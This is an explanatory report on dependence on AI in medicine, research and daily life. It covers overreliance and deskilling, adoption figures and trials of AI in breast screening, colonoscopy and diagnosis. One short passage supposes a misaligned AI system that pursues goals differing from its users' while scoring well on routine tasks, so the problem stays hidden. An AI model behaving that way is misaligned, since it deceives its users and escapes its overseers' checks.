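# Dependence on AI in medicine, research and daily decisions, and what it means for autonomy and resilience

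## What does it mean to depend on an AI system?

A person, institution or society depends on an artificial intelligence (AI) system if they would do markedly worse after losing it. Such dependence has become a practical concern because AI systems now take part in work that people used to do from their own knowledge. Doctors look at scans on which software has marked suspicious spots. Scientists get summaries and code from large language models (LLMs), AI models that are trained on text and can answer questions, write and operate software tools. Other people ask the same models about money, health and family.

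Psychologists who studied control rooms and cockpits had raised concerns about dependence on automation by the early 1980s, before today's AI systems existed. The vocabulary is still unsettled, and a claim that is true of "reliance" can be false of "dependence", so the terms need some care.

### Use, reliance, overreliance and dependence

People can use an AI system without depending on it. Someone might ask a chatbot when a tax return is due, but go by the date in the tax office's letter. A radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical images, might have software that marks possible tumours on chest X-rays, but write her report before she looks at the marks.

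*Reliance* begins when a person acts on the output, as when the taxpayer puts the chatbot's date in the diary or the radiologist orders a further scan because of the system's mark. If the output is right, both have done well, and ignoring it would have been an error, which researchers call underreliance. *Delegation* goes further, in that the person lets the system make or carry out the decision, as when the taxpayer has an AI assistant file the return.

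*Overreliance* is reliance on an AI system in cases where it is wrong and the user could have known it. Someone accepts a wrong date from the system although a letter with the correct one lies open on the desk. A radiologist dismisses a shadow she would normally have pursued because the software left it unmarked. One common explanation is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that overreliance is a behavior, whereas trust is a state of mind. It defines overreliance more broadly than this report does, as any reliance beyond what the system's abilities warrant. The narrower definition is useful in practice because it picks out the cases where training users to be vigilant could help. A patient who has no means of checking a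 wrong answer may suffer the same harm as the radiologist's patient, but such training would not have prevented it.

Researchers usually measure overreliance by counting how often people follow incorrect advice, and underreliance by counting how often they reject correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes a newer method, from 2023, in which people give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Switching from a wrong answer to correct advice counts as good reliance. Without the first answer, nobody can tell whether a radiologist who agrees with the software relied on it or reached the same view independently. Neither method works well when there is no wrong output to detect, as with chatbots used for company. For these, *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) identifies overreliance by patterns visible in the conversations, such as use that becomes compulsive or crowds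 out other people.

Dependence is a situation rather than a single decision. The taxpayer has left the paperwork to a chatbot for years and could no longer complete a return alone. The radiology department has planned its staffing around the software and cannot get through a day's scans without it. Both could be dependent without ever having accepted a wrong answer. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise distinguish single failures of judgement from a lasting pattern of substitution, and note that either can occur without the other.

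Whether dependence is bad is therefore a separate question. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a study of software engineers, treats it as a functional adaptation in which people build a tool into their work because it saves effort or improves results. The young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) used the word less neutrally, to describe habitual use, handing over tasks and a feeling that their own abilities were fading. Some felt distress when the chatbot was unavailable. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real LLM conversations, describes an extreme form, in which users asked a chatbot whether to shower or eat first. But distress is an unreliable sign of dependence, because people can depend heavily on a system and feel calm about it, as a group of accountants discussed below did.

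### A measure with three quantities

A better test compares how well people do a task before they adopt the tool (B), with the tool (A), and after the tool is gone (W). Suppose, with invented scores out of 100, that B is 70, A is 85 and W is 62.

| Quantity | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the tool | A − B | 85 − 70 = 15 |
| Skill loss | B − W | 70 − 62 = 8 |
| Withdrawal loss | A − W | 85 − 62 = 23 |

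The withdrawal loss is the sum of the other two, so a tool can create dependence without damaging anyone's skill. If W had stayed at 70, users would still drop 15 points on losing the tool, but only because it had helped them by that much.

The 8 points of skill loss represent *deskilling*, the decline of a skill through lack of practice. *Never-skilling* is the failure to acquire a skill because the AI system did the work during training. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with the set of three terms that includes these two and *mis-skilling*, which means learning faulty methods from faulty output. A newcomer who never learned the task has no B of her own, so the comparison has to be with what training without the tool would have given her.

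High scores with the tool do not show any of this. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) interviews Kevin Crowston, an information scientist, who describes programmers who perform well because they are "borrowing skills from the AI" without developing those skills themselves. Researchers have to take the tool away to find W. The Polish colonoscopy study that Lenharo reports did this and found that doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% before adoption to 22.4% after it.

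If the tool in the invented example is available for a share a of the time, average performance is 85a + 62(1 − a), or 62 + 23a. This exceeds the old level of 70 when a is above about 35%. In general, the tool raises average performance when its availability exceeds the skill loss divided by the withdrawal loss (here, 8/23). Few employers would keep a tool that failed two days in three, so this condition is easy to meet. At 99% availability the average is 84.8, nearly 15 points better than before. Even if newcomers who never learned the skill scored only 40 without the tool, the break-even availability would rise to just two thirds.

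Dependence can therefore improve average performance considerably, but an average doesn't show when the losses happen or who bears them. If a hundred doctors each lose the tool for 1% of the year, but on different days, there are nearly always colleagues working at 85 who can take the difficult patients. If all hundred use one supplier and it fails, they all drop to 62 together for three to four days a year, and no one nearby is doing better. The annual average is 84.8 in both cases. The average also treats every point as equal, although a hospital that needs a score of 65 to operate safely would have to close at 62.

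Another weakness of the sum is its assumption that people face the same tasks without the tool as with it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

They often are not, for reasons that *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) sets out for process plants, with examples from aircraft. Bainbridge observed that designers tend to regard human operators as unreliable and try to replace them, but leave them the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. Operators end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, chiefly watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

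Operators need practice to take over from an automatic system, but they get little of it while the system is running the process. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level by hand smoothly and with few movements, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. After years of watching automatic controls, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Theoretical knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who steps in during an emergency has no time to build up that picture. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the task requires more than average skill from an operator whose skill has declined.

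Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. When a computer makes decisions because human judgement is not good enough, a person relying on that same judgement cannot properly check them. Bainbridge called such monitoring "an impossible task". Doctors face the same difficulty when their job is to confirm the findings of software that outperforms them.

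Two of her points apply to the measure above. The first generation to supervise automatic plants were former manual operators, who relied on skills that their successors could not be expected to have, so W would fall again when they retired. The most successful systems, which hardly ever need human intervention, may also need the greatest spending on training, because the very high a that made the calculations look so good deprives people of practice.

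Bainbridge argued, from other people's studies rather than an experiment of her own, that automating a task does not necessarily remove its difficulties. She did not oppose automation. She thought only an automatic response would do for failures that unfold within seconds, and some of the flight-simulator research she reviewed found that pilots performed better with an autopilot when the workload was high. Her claim has lasted well. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) returned to it in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* because society had become highly dependent on complex technological systems.

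### An accounting firm that lost its software

Firms rarely take a successful tool away, which makes W hard to observe in ordinary work. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a firm that did, an IT services company with almost 1,000 employees whose business included keeping other companies' accounts. For years its accountants had used a program, which was not AI, to handle fixed assets such as buildings, machines and cars. These lose value over time, and Finnish rules allow the write-down in a company's accounts not to match the one in its tax return, so someone must keep track of the difference. The program did the calculations and produced reports ready for the tax office.

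In 2015 managers replaced the program with a general accounting system that had no such function. The accountants had to do the work in spreadsheets and found that they had forgotten how (deskilling), except for one who had started after the program arrived and had never learned (never-skilling). They could not tell the managers which functions the new system needed, because the old one had carried out steps they did not know existed, one of which then went undone for two years.

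*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a fuller account by the same group, adds that clients and the tax agency spotted the resulting errors, and that the firm had to call in consultants from the old program's supplier to correct them. There had been none of the usual warning signs. The program was reliable, the tax office was content, and one accountant recalled that "there was no danger" because it worked. The firm had made one employee responsible for keeping everyone's knowledge up to date, but that person left soon after the change. The remaining employees studied the regulations, worked backwards from old reports and attended courses, and by mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving.

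The case is good evidence that skill loss can go unnoticed until a tool is removed, but weak evidence about how common or how large such losses are. It concerns one firm. Only three interviewees in the 2018 study had worked with both systems, and the researchers relied on memories rather than test scores. The length of use is also uncertain, reported as over a decade in the first account and seven years in the second. It is also unclear whether the skill was worth keeping. The team's manager valued the regained know-how but thought margins in outsourced accounting were so thin that automation was the right choice.

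### Persons, institutions and societies

The accountants depended on the program as individuals, and so did their firm, but either kind of dependence can exist without the other. An institution may depend on a system even though every employee could do the work unaided, because it no longer employs enough of them. Conversely, a firm where most staff have lost a skill can get by if a few people keep it up and are on duty when they are needed. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues also note that as a firm's own competence declines, its supplier gains bargaining power.

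The firm recovered partly because help was available outside it. A society in which most institutions depend on the same system has no such outside help. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call it enfeeblement when people in general depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves, and note that this could happen without any single system behaving badly. For a society, the danger is *correlated failure*, meaning failures that affect many users at once because they share a system or a supplier. *Resilience* is the ability of a society or institution to keep essential functions going through such a failure and to recover. It comes largely from having a *fallback*, meaning people, procedures or a second system that can take over.

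### Why electricity and calculators are only a partial comparison

Depending on AI is partly like depending on electricity, which modern societies already do with little regret. People have always let skills lapse when a tool made them obsolete, and keeping up useless skills takes time from learning others. But a power cut is obvious, whereas a wrong diagnosis from an AI system may go unnoticed. The electricity grid also still needs people to supervise, adjust and repair it, as Bainbridge noted in her opening paragraph.

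Calculators are a closer comparison because they replace a mental skill. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that losing speed at mental arithmetic matters little, because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. But they argue that LLMs could weaken reasoning, writing and judgement together, and are not yet reliable across those fields. The claim about weakened skills is a prediction, and the claim about reliability may become less true as the systems improve. Even then, people would need judgement to decide whether to believe an answer. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who led the accounting study, says in Lenharo's article that satellite navigation eroded one skill, whereas generative AI automates thinking and interpretation.

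Handing over judgement can also affect *autonomy*, a person's ability and standing to direct their own life by reasons they can examine and endorse. Asking a calculator for 17% of 340 doesn't reduce a person's autonomy, but asking an LLM whether to leave a marriage may, and there is no answer key to check the reply against.

The last difference is that a calculator has no goals, so its owner needs to worry only about whether it works. *Misalignment* is an AI system's pursuit of goals that differ from those of its users or developers, and Grey and Segerie stress that it can arise even when everyone involved means well. A misaligned system might be available all day and score highly on every routine task, so the problem would not show up in the calculations with A, B and W.

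## How far do medicine, research and daily life rely on AI, and how far are they expected to?

Adoption figures rarely measure how well people would perform if they lost the tool. Most count the people who have access to a system or have ever used it, and a few record how often they use it. Researchers know a good deal about how many questions American doctors ask chatbots, for example, but very little about how those doctors would manage if the chatbots stopped working.

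### Doctors

The usual figure for medicine is 81% of US physicians, from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which 1,692 physicians answered in January and early February. The association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, describes this as the share who use AI in their practices. The survey report labels it "any awareness or use" and includes in it 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. When given a list of 17 AI applications, 72% of physicians picked at least one.

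| Physicians' answer | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use at least one listed application | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| Unsure what their practice offers | not an option | 18% | 9% |
| No reported use | 62% | 34% | 19% |

The press release compares the 81% with the 38% of 2023. The closer comparison is between 38% and 72%, which still means the share nearly doubled in three years. Even this comparison is approximate, because the list of applications had grown and the 2026 results include partly completed questionnaires.

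The 72% includes both physicians who use AI to draft all their notes and those who use it to translate a leaflet twice a year. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Between 28% and 30% used AI for each of three other tasks: discharge instructions and care plans, billing codes and visit notes, and summaries of patients' charts. Only 17% used it to help with diagnosis. The association asked physicians how often they use AI in their private lives, and 35% said daily, but it did not ask how often they use it at work.

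Wolters Kluwer, which sells reference software to hospitals, surveyed doctors on how often they use AI at work. Its *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing* reports that 52% use generative AI (systems that produce text or images, including LLMs) every day, and 9% never do. The share using AI several times a day rose from 10% in 2025 to 38% in 2026. The company has a commercial interest in high figures, but usage records from another company are consistent with these.

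OpenEvidence runs a chatbot that answers clinical questions from the medical literature. Advertisements from drug and device makers fund the service, which is free to licensed US clinicians. Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) cites the company's statement to NBC News in May that about 650,000 US physicians used the service, in nearly 27 million clinical encounters in April alone. Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* puts the share of US doctors using it at 65%, and cites a Bloomberg report from seven months earlier that the company had signed up half of the country's doctors. The company's website still claimed 65% in October, but Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026) notes that this is the company's own figure and not an independent measurement.

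A study published in the medical journal *JAMA* on 15 October 2026 allows a partial check of OpenEvidence's claim in May that 650,000 physicians used its platform. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital analysed the platform's records from January 2024 to June 2026. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that they counted 952,008 clinicians who had asked a question, of whom 556,200 were physicians and the rest nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The physician count is about 94,000 below the company's figure. If 650,000 is 65% of US doctors, 556,200 is about 56%. The company may count accounts never used to ask a question, or the researchers may have left some users out. OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the study's co-authors, but did not fund it.

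The company may also have been counting every question as a clinical encounter, in which case three questions from a doctor about one patient would count as three encounters. In June 2026, the platform's 703,265 active users asked an average of 39.5 questions each. That makes nearly 28 million questions, close to the number of encounters the company had reported for April.

Even with these corrections, the platform has grown remarkably from its 355 active users in January 2024. The share of users who came back the following month rose from about 70% in early 2024 to 90% in 2026, and the average of 39.5 questions a month is more than one a day, which is good evidence of frequent use. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* adds that 51.9% of queries concerned clinical decisions, and that doctors often asked about fields outside their own specialty.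 About 70% of surgeons' questions were on non-surgical topics. Doctors know less about these fields, so they would presumably lose more if the tool disappeared. But they might also have a textbook, a rival service or a colleague to consult, and the records cannot show how well any of these would replace it.

### Authorised devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the medical devices containing AI that it has allowed on sale. Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counted 1,614 in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Radiology accounts for 1,230, or 76%, and cardiology for 154. A study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* also found that growth was concentrated in specialties that work with images, and that many specialties responsible for much of the country's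 clinical work have few devices.

This figure measures access rather than use, since an authorised device may be running in a thousand hospitals or in none. Authorisation also doesn't always mean that the maker has tested the device on new patients. Of the 1,614 devices, 1,553 came through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Mesko notes that this procedure requires no new clinical trials.

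Mesko also reports that none of the devices uses generative AI or an LLM. The FDA may not yet be able to spot every device that does, since in its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* it asks manufacturers to mention such functions in their public summaries so that it can identify them. But if Mesko is right, the list leaves out the kind of system to which clinicians now send tens of millions of questions a month, and a count of devices misses the fastest-growing part of medicine's reliance on AI. In October 2026 the FDA was still collecting comments on how to regulate devices built on generative AI.

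### Patients

Between a fifth and a third of US adults turn to chatbots about their health, depending on the poll. An October 2025 Pew survey, reported by PBS, found that about 2 in 10 get health information from chatbots at least sometimes, while about 85% get it from health care providers. A West Health and Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025 found that one in four had used AI for health information or advice (West Health, 2026). In a late February 2026 poll by the health policy organisation KFF, 41% of those who use AI for health information had uploaded personal material such as test results. This group made up 13% of the public, so about a third of all adults must have been using AI for health information.

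More than half of the users in the West Health survey turned to AI before or after seeing a doctor. Without the chatbot, most of them would be less prepared for the appointment but little worse off otherwise. A smaller group told Gallup they had used AI because care was too expensive or inconvenient. Counting users doesn't show how much each person depends on AI. For someone who can't get an appointment, the chatbot may be the only adviser available, so one question a year could amount to more dependence than daily use by someone with a good family doctor.

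Pew Research Center asked again in June 2026 and found that nearly all who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. This measures satisfaction, but patients often cannot judge whether the advice was right.

### Scientists

AI use has risen similarly among researchers. In *ExplanAItions* (2025), the publisher Wiley's survey of about 2,400 researchers worldwide, 84% used AI tools in their work, up from 57% a year earlier, and 62% used them specifically for research or publishing tasks. Like the 72% figure for physicians, these figures count anyone who uses the tools at all.

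Researchers can estimate how much scientists use LLMs for writing without relying on what scientists admit to. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) examined the abstracts, or summaries, of more than 15 million papers. After ChatGPT appeared, certain words that LLMs favour, such as "delves", suddenly became much more common. The researchers used data from earlier years to estimate how many abstracts would have contained such words anyway, and subtracted that from the actual number. They concluded that LLMs had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and up to 40% in some groups of papers. The 13.5% is a minimum because an LLM can rewrite an abstract without using any of these words. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues,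 2025) used a different statistical method and estimated up to 22% for computer science by September 2024.

Both estimates are now two years old, and the true share has probably risen since. It will also be harder to detect as authors learn which words reveal LLM use. Neither method can distinguish a scientist who had an LLM correct her English from one who had it write the abstract, although the first could do without it much more easily. An abstract is also only a small part of a project that may have taken years, and it is harder to see from outside how much of the reading, coding and analysis scientists hand over. The figures showing the most reliance on AI come from AI companies' own laboratories. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the work there.

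### Daily life

OpenAI put the number of people who use ChatGPT each week at 1.2 billion in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). That is roughly one in seven people on Earth, if each user is a different person. A weekly user may have asked for one recipe or used the chatbot to handle every dispute with a landlord, so the figure measures how widespread regular use is, but not how much people delegate to ChatGPT.

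In the United States, Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found that 51% use chatbots. The figure in February was 49%, and with a margin of error of ±1.8 points, the difference could be due to chance. Guskin and Schreier (2026), in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, compare the 49% with 33% in 2024, but Pew changed its question in between, from whether people had *ever used* a chatbot to whether they *ever do*. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up should answer yes to the old question and no to the new one, so the growth since 2024 was probably at least as large as the difference between the two figures. About half of American adults say they do not use chatbots, though many of them will encounter AI in search results or a bank's fraud checks without choosing to.

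In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), Pew found that about three quarters of US adults would accept at least a little help from AI with day-to-day activities. However, about two thirds thought AI should have no part in judging whether two people could fall in love. People evidently distinguish between chores and personal judgements, but an opinion poll can't establish whether they keep to that distinction when they use a chatbot.

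### What the experts expect

Elon University has asked technology experts about the future since 2005. In the latest study from its Imagining the Digital Future Center, *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (2026), the great majority of the experts called for institutions to lead a coordinated effort to help people and systems cope with AI.

In a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 82% of those who answered the multiple-choice questions expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within ten years, and another 13% expected this within ten to twenty. Asked how far AI would by then "influence, guide or control" people's activities and choices, 19% said in nearly all of them and 37% said in most. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, the centre invited more than 4,000 people to take part, including AI executives,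 academics, officials and critics of the technology. It received 386 replies, 249 of them with at least a sentence or two of written comment (*Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements*).

The question covered influence as well as control, so the result doesn't show that most of the experts expect AI to run most of human life. A navigation app *influences* the route of a driver who overrules it half the time, whereas a system that denies someone a loan *controls* the outcome. A respondent who expected only influence could have ticked "most". The survey also had no question about how well people would do without the systems, which a forecast of dependence would need.

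Among the experts, 31% thought most people would be more satisfied than not with AI's influence over their lives, 32% thought the opposite, and 33% expected an even balance. Just over half (53%) expected most people to be very or somewhat resilient in adjusting, while 45% expected little or no resilience.

In an essay in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Cultivating Human Agency*, Alf Rehn, a professor of innovation at the University of Southern Denmark, describes people who let AI write the email, then the report, then the reasons for a decision, until their job is to click "approve" on systems they no longer understand. He argues that they will look resilient because work will still be getting done. He is predicting for office work in general what happened at the accounting firm. Another contributor, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and critic of AI panic, expects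 many more people to gain access to knowledge and expertise. A few contributors considered human extinction the more urgent worry.

The centre calls its own study non-scientific, for good reason. Pew draws its respondents from a panel meant to represent all US adults, so it can calculate a margin of error. Elon had no list of all the world's AI experts to sample from, because none exists. It wrote to people it knew of, about half of them from earlier studies, and encouraged them to pass the link on. Fewer than one in ten of those invited replied, and people who expect AI to change little have less reason to respond. The 82% therefore describes only the people who answered, and it should not be given a margin of error.

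The essay prompt asked those who foresaw a much larger role for AI what actions "we" must take right now to reinforce resilience, so it is unsurprising that most essays called for action. The study is useful for the range of arguments it collects. It also provides a little evidence on reliance. Of the 197 essayists who answered a question about their own habits, 26% had used an LLM at least somewhat in writing their essays.

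An earlier study by Pew and Elon, *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), asked 540 experts whether, by 2035, designers would make smart machines and systems that let people easily control most decisions involving technology. Of these, 56% said no and 44% said yes. They answered in mid-2022, months before ChatGPT came out, so concern about losing control predates its release. The two studies don't show a trend because they asked different volunteers different questions, and 2035 is still nine years away.

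### Capability is not adoption

Forecasts of when AI will reach advanced capabilities differ by decades. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (*Research acceleration*, September 2026), though this is a company's target more than a neutral estimate. In July 2026, about 1,900 participants on the forecasting website Metaculus collectively predicted that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports much later dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have outstanding records of past predictions, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100.

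Part of the gap comes from definitions. The institute's definition requires AI to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, but a society could depend heavily on systems that fall far short of that. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress, so the later dates should get somewhat less weight.

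Even a perfect forecast of AI's capabilities would not show when people will use the systems, let alone depend on them. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). That growth is steady but slower than the improvement in the models. To adopt AI, a firm has to find the money, train staff, protect its data and settle who is liable for mistakes. In an American Medical Association survey, 88% of physicians said it was important to their adoption of AI tools that a trusted body had validated safety and effectiveness. Respondents also ranked clear liability rules highest of seven possible regulatory measures.

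OpenEvidence spread so quickly because doctors could sign up on their own, free of charge, without waiting for a purchasing committee. Anupam Jena, the *JAMA* study's corresponding author, contrasts this with electronic health records. Harvard Medical School quotes him as saying that those spread slowly until the government regulated. The speed of adoption thus depends a good deal on who has to agree to it. Individuals can change their habits within months, while institutions take years to rebuild their procedures around a tool and are also slower to undo the change.

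Exame reports that in March 2026 the New York hospital group Mount Sinai announced it would add the AI tool OpenEvidence to its electronic records, so that doctors, nurses and pharmacists could consult it without leaving the patient's file.

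## Do doctors decide better with AI, and do they notice when it is wrong?

The best evidence that AI can improve doctors' decisions comes from screening, where software looks for one kind of abnormality in an image and researchers can find out later who had the disease. The evidence is thinner for diagnosis in general, where a doctor must work out what is wrong from a mix of symptoms and test results. It is least reassuring for cases where the AI is wrong.

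### Breast screening

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial in south-west Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading mammograms, which are breast X-rays. For half the women, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in European screening programmes. For the other half, commercial software first gave each mammogram a risk score (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read the roughly one in ten with high scores. The software also marked suspicious spots on the riskier images, but radiologists were told to read each image before switching the marks on.

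With AI, the radiologists found 338 cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women), compared with 262 (5.0 per 1,000) with standard reading. They did 44% fewer readings because most mammograms needed only one radiologist. False alarms were about equally common in both groups. The trial tested the whole arrangement at once, so it can't separate the benefit of the marks from the benefit of knowing in advance which images were risky.

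Finding more cancers helps only if some of them would have done harm, and screening also finds tumours that never would have, a problem called overdiagnosis. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, mostly small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were still confined to where they began, and about half were high grade. Hernström and colleagues conclude that AI probably helps find dangerous cancers early, which is reasonable, but the tumour types alone cannot prove it.

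A more direct test is to count *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between two screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, in women whose screening found nothing. Radiologists missed some of these tumours on the mammogram, while others grew later. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look again at the mammograms from 119 Swiss cases. They saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%), so more careful human reading could have caught at most about a third of these cancers at screening.

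MASAI's main aim was to show that AI-supported reading was *non-inferior* on interval cancers, meaning that the data would rule out a rate more than 20% higher than without AI. The researchers set this margin beforehand. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.65 to 1.18. Its upper end is below 1.20, so AI-supported reading was non-inferior.

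The interval also includes 1, which would mean no difference. The journal's announcement, carried in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), still presents the result as a 12% reduction. The counts were 82 with AI and 93 without, and a difference of 11 women among more than 100,000 could easily be chance. The firmer finding is that screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers that came to light by the end of follow-up, compared with 73.8% without it.

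MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer. It also tested one AI system with one make of mammography machine in one country, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience, so results may differ elsewhere. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies up to 2025, found that the accuracy of such software varied so much between settings that each screening programme should test it locally before using it.

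### Colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer over several years. AI software analyses the video and draws a box around anything that looks like an adenoma. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

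Across 41 randomised trials, this rate was 44.8% with the software and 37.4% without it (The Hospitalist, 2025). Results vary widely between trials. A British trial found 56.6% with the software and 48.4% without it (Healio, 2024), but in German private practices the figures were 34.5% and 32.9%, a difference that chance could explain. heise online's *Colonoscopy study* notes that the ten German doctors had each performed over 10,000 colonoscopies, so they may have had little room to improve. The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Experience does not consistently explain the results, however. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Danish trial in which experienced doctors clearly improved with AI and less experienced ones did not.

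Doctors in a trial know they are being watched, and most studies of ordinary practice had not found the same benefit. The US Veterans Health Administration therefore tried the software in its own hospitals. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) covers more than 334,000 procedures at 42 randomly chosen facilities that received the devices and 97 that did not. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities with the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. That is a relative gain of nearly five percentage points, or about one more patient in twenty with an adenoma found.

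Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News that doctors at every level improved to a similar extent, although he had expected weaker doctors to benefit most (*AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*). The researchers had no record of whether a doctor used the device in a given examination, so they measured the effect of having it available. In a survey of doctors who had the devices, 40% saw no effect on their own detection rate (Calafiore, 2026, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*), and some of them may have been right.

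It is less clear how many cancers this prevents. Zhang and colleagues cite a 3% lower risk of bowel cancer after a colonoscopy for each additional percentage point in the adenoma detection rate. If that held for AI, a five-point increase would be a substantial benefit. But doctors who find more adenomas unaided may also be more thorough in other ways, whereas the software mainly detects additional very small growths, most of which would never become cancer. The Veterans study had no data on the growths' size and found no significant difference in cancer detection.

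The American Gastroenterological Association's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* recommends neither for nor against the software, explaining that the evidence on cancer cases and deaths is of very low certainty. The association's panel relied on a simulation, which estimated that for every 10,000 people the software would prevent 11 cancers and two deaths but lead to 635 more follow-up colonoscopies. If the simulation is right, that is about 58 extra colonoscopies for each cancer prevented.

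*Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025), a guideline from a panel working with the medical journal *The BMJ*, weakly recommends against routine use, based on much the same evidence. Shahnaz Sultan, who led the AGA panel, also co-wrote this guideline. The Veterans Health Administration already had its own results when it bought devices for all its facilities. These bodies agree that doctors find more adenomas with AI, but differ on how much a probable but unmeasured benefit is worth. A trial under way in Europe should help by counting cancers and deaths.

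### Diagnosis with a chatbot

A doctor can immediately inspect what a box on a screen marks, whereas an LLM can offer a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a plausible argument for each.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4, then a leading LLM, makes doctors better at diagnosis. They gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All the doctors could use their usual reference works and search engines, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from awarded points for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. A score of 76% therefore means 76% of the available points, not that 76% of the diagnoses were right.

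The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 4 points worse to 8 points better, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases. Its estimated advantage over doctors working without it was 16 points, but the interval was wide (2 to 30 points) because there were only six cases.

Many of the doctors may never have seen the GPT-4 answers that scored 92%, so the trial does not show that they ignored excellent answers. The researchers had carefully refined the instructions they gave GPT-4, whereas the doctors wrote their own, and a third of the doctors had used it at most once before. Goh and colleagues suggest training doctors to write better instructions, or building good ones into the software.

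Whether AI helps may also depend on the kind of question. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial of 92 doctors deciding how to treat and manage patients, those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that they also spent more time on each case, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking for longer.

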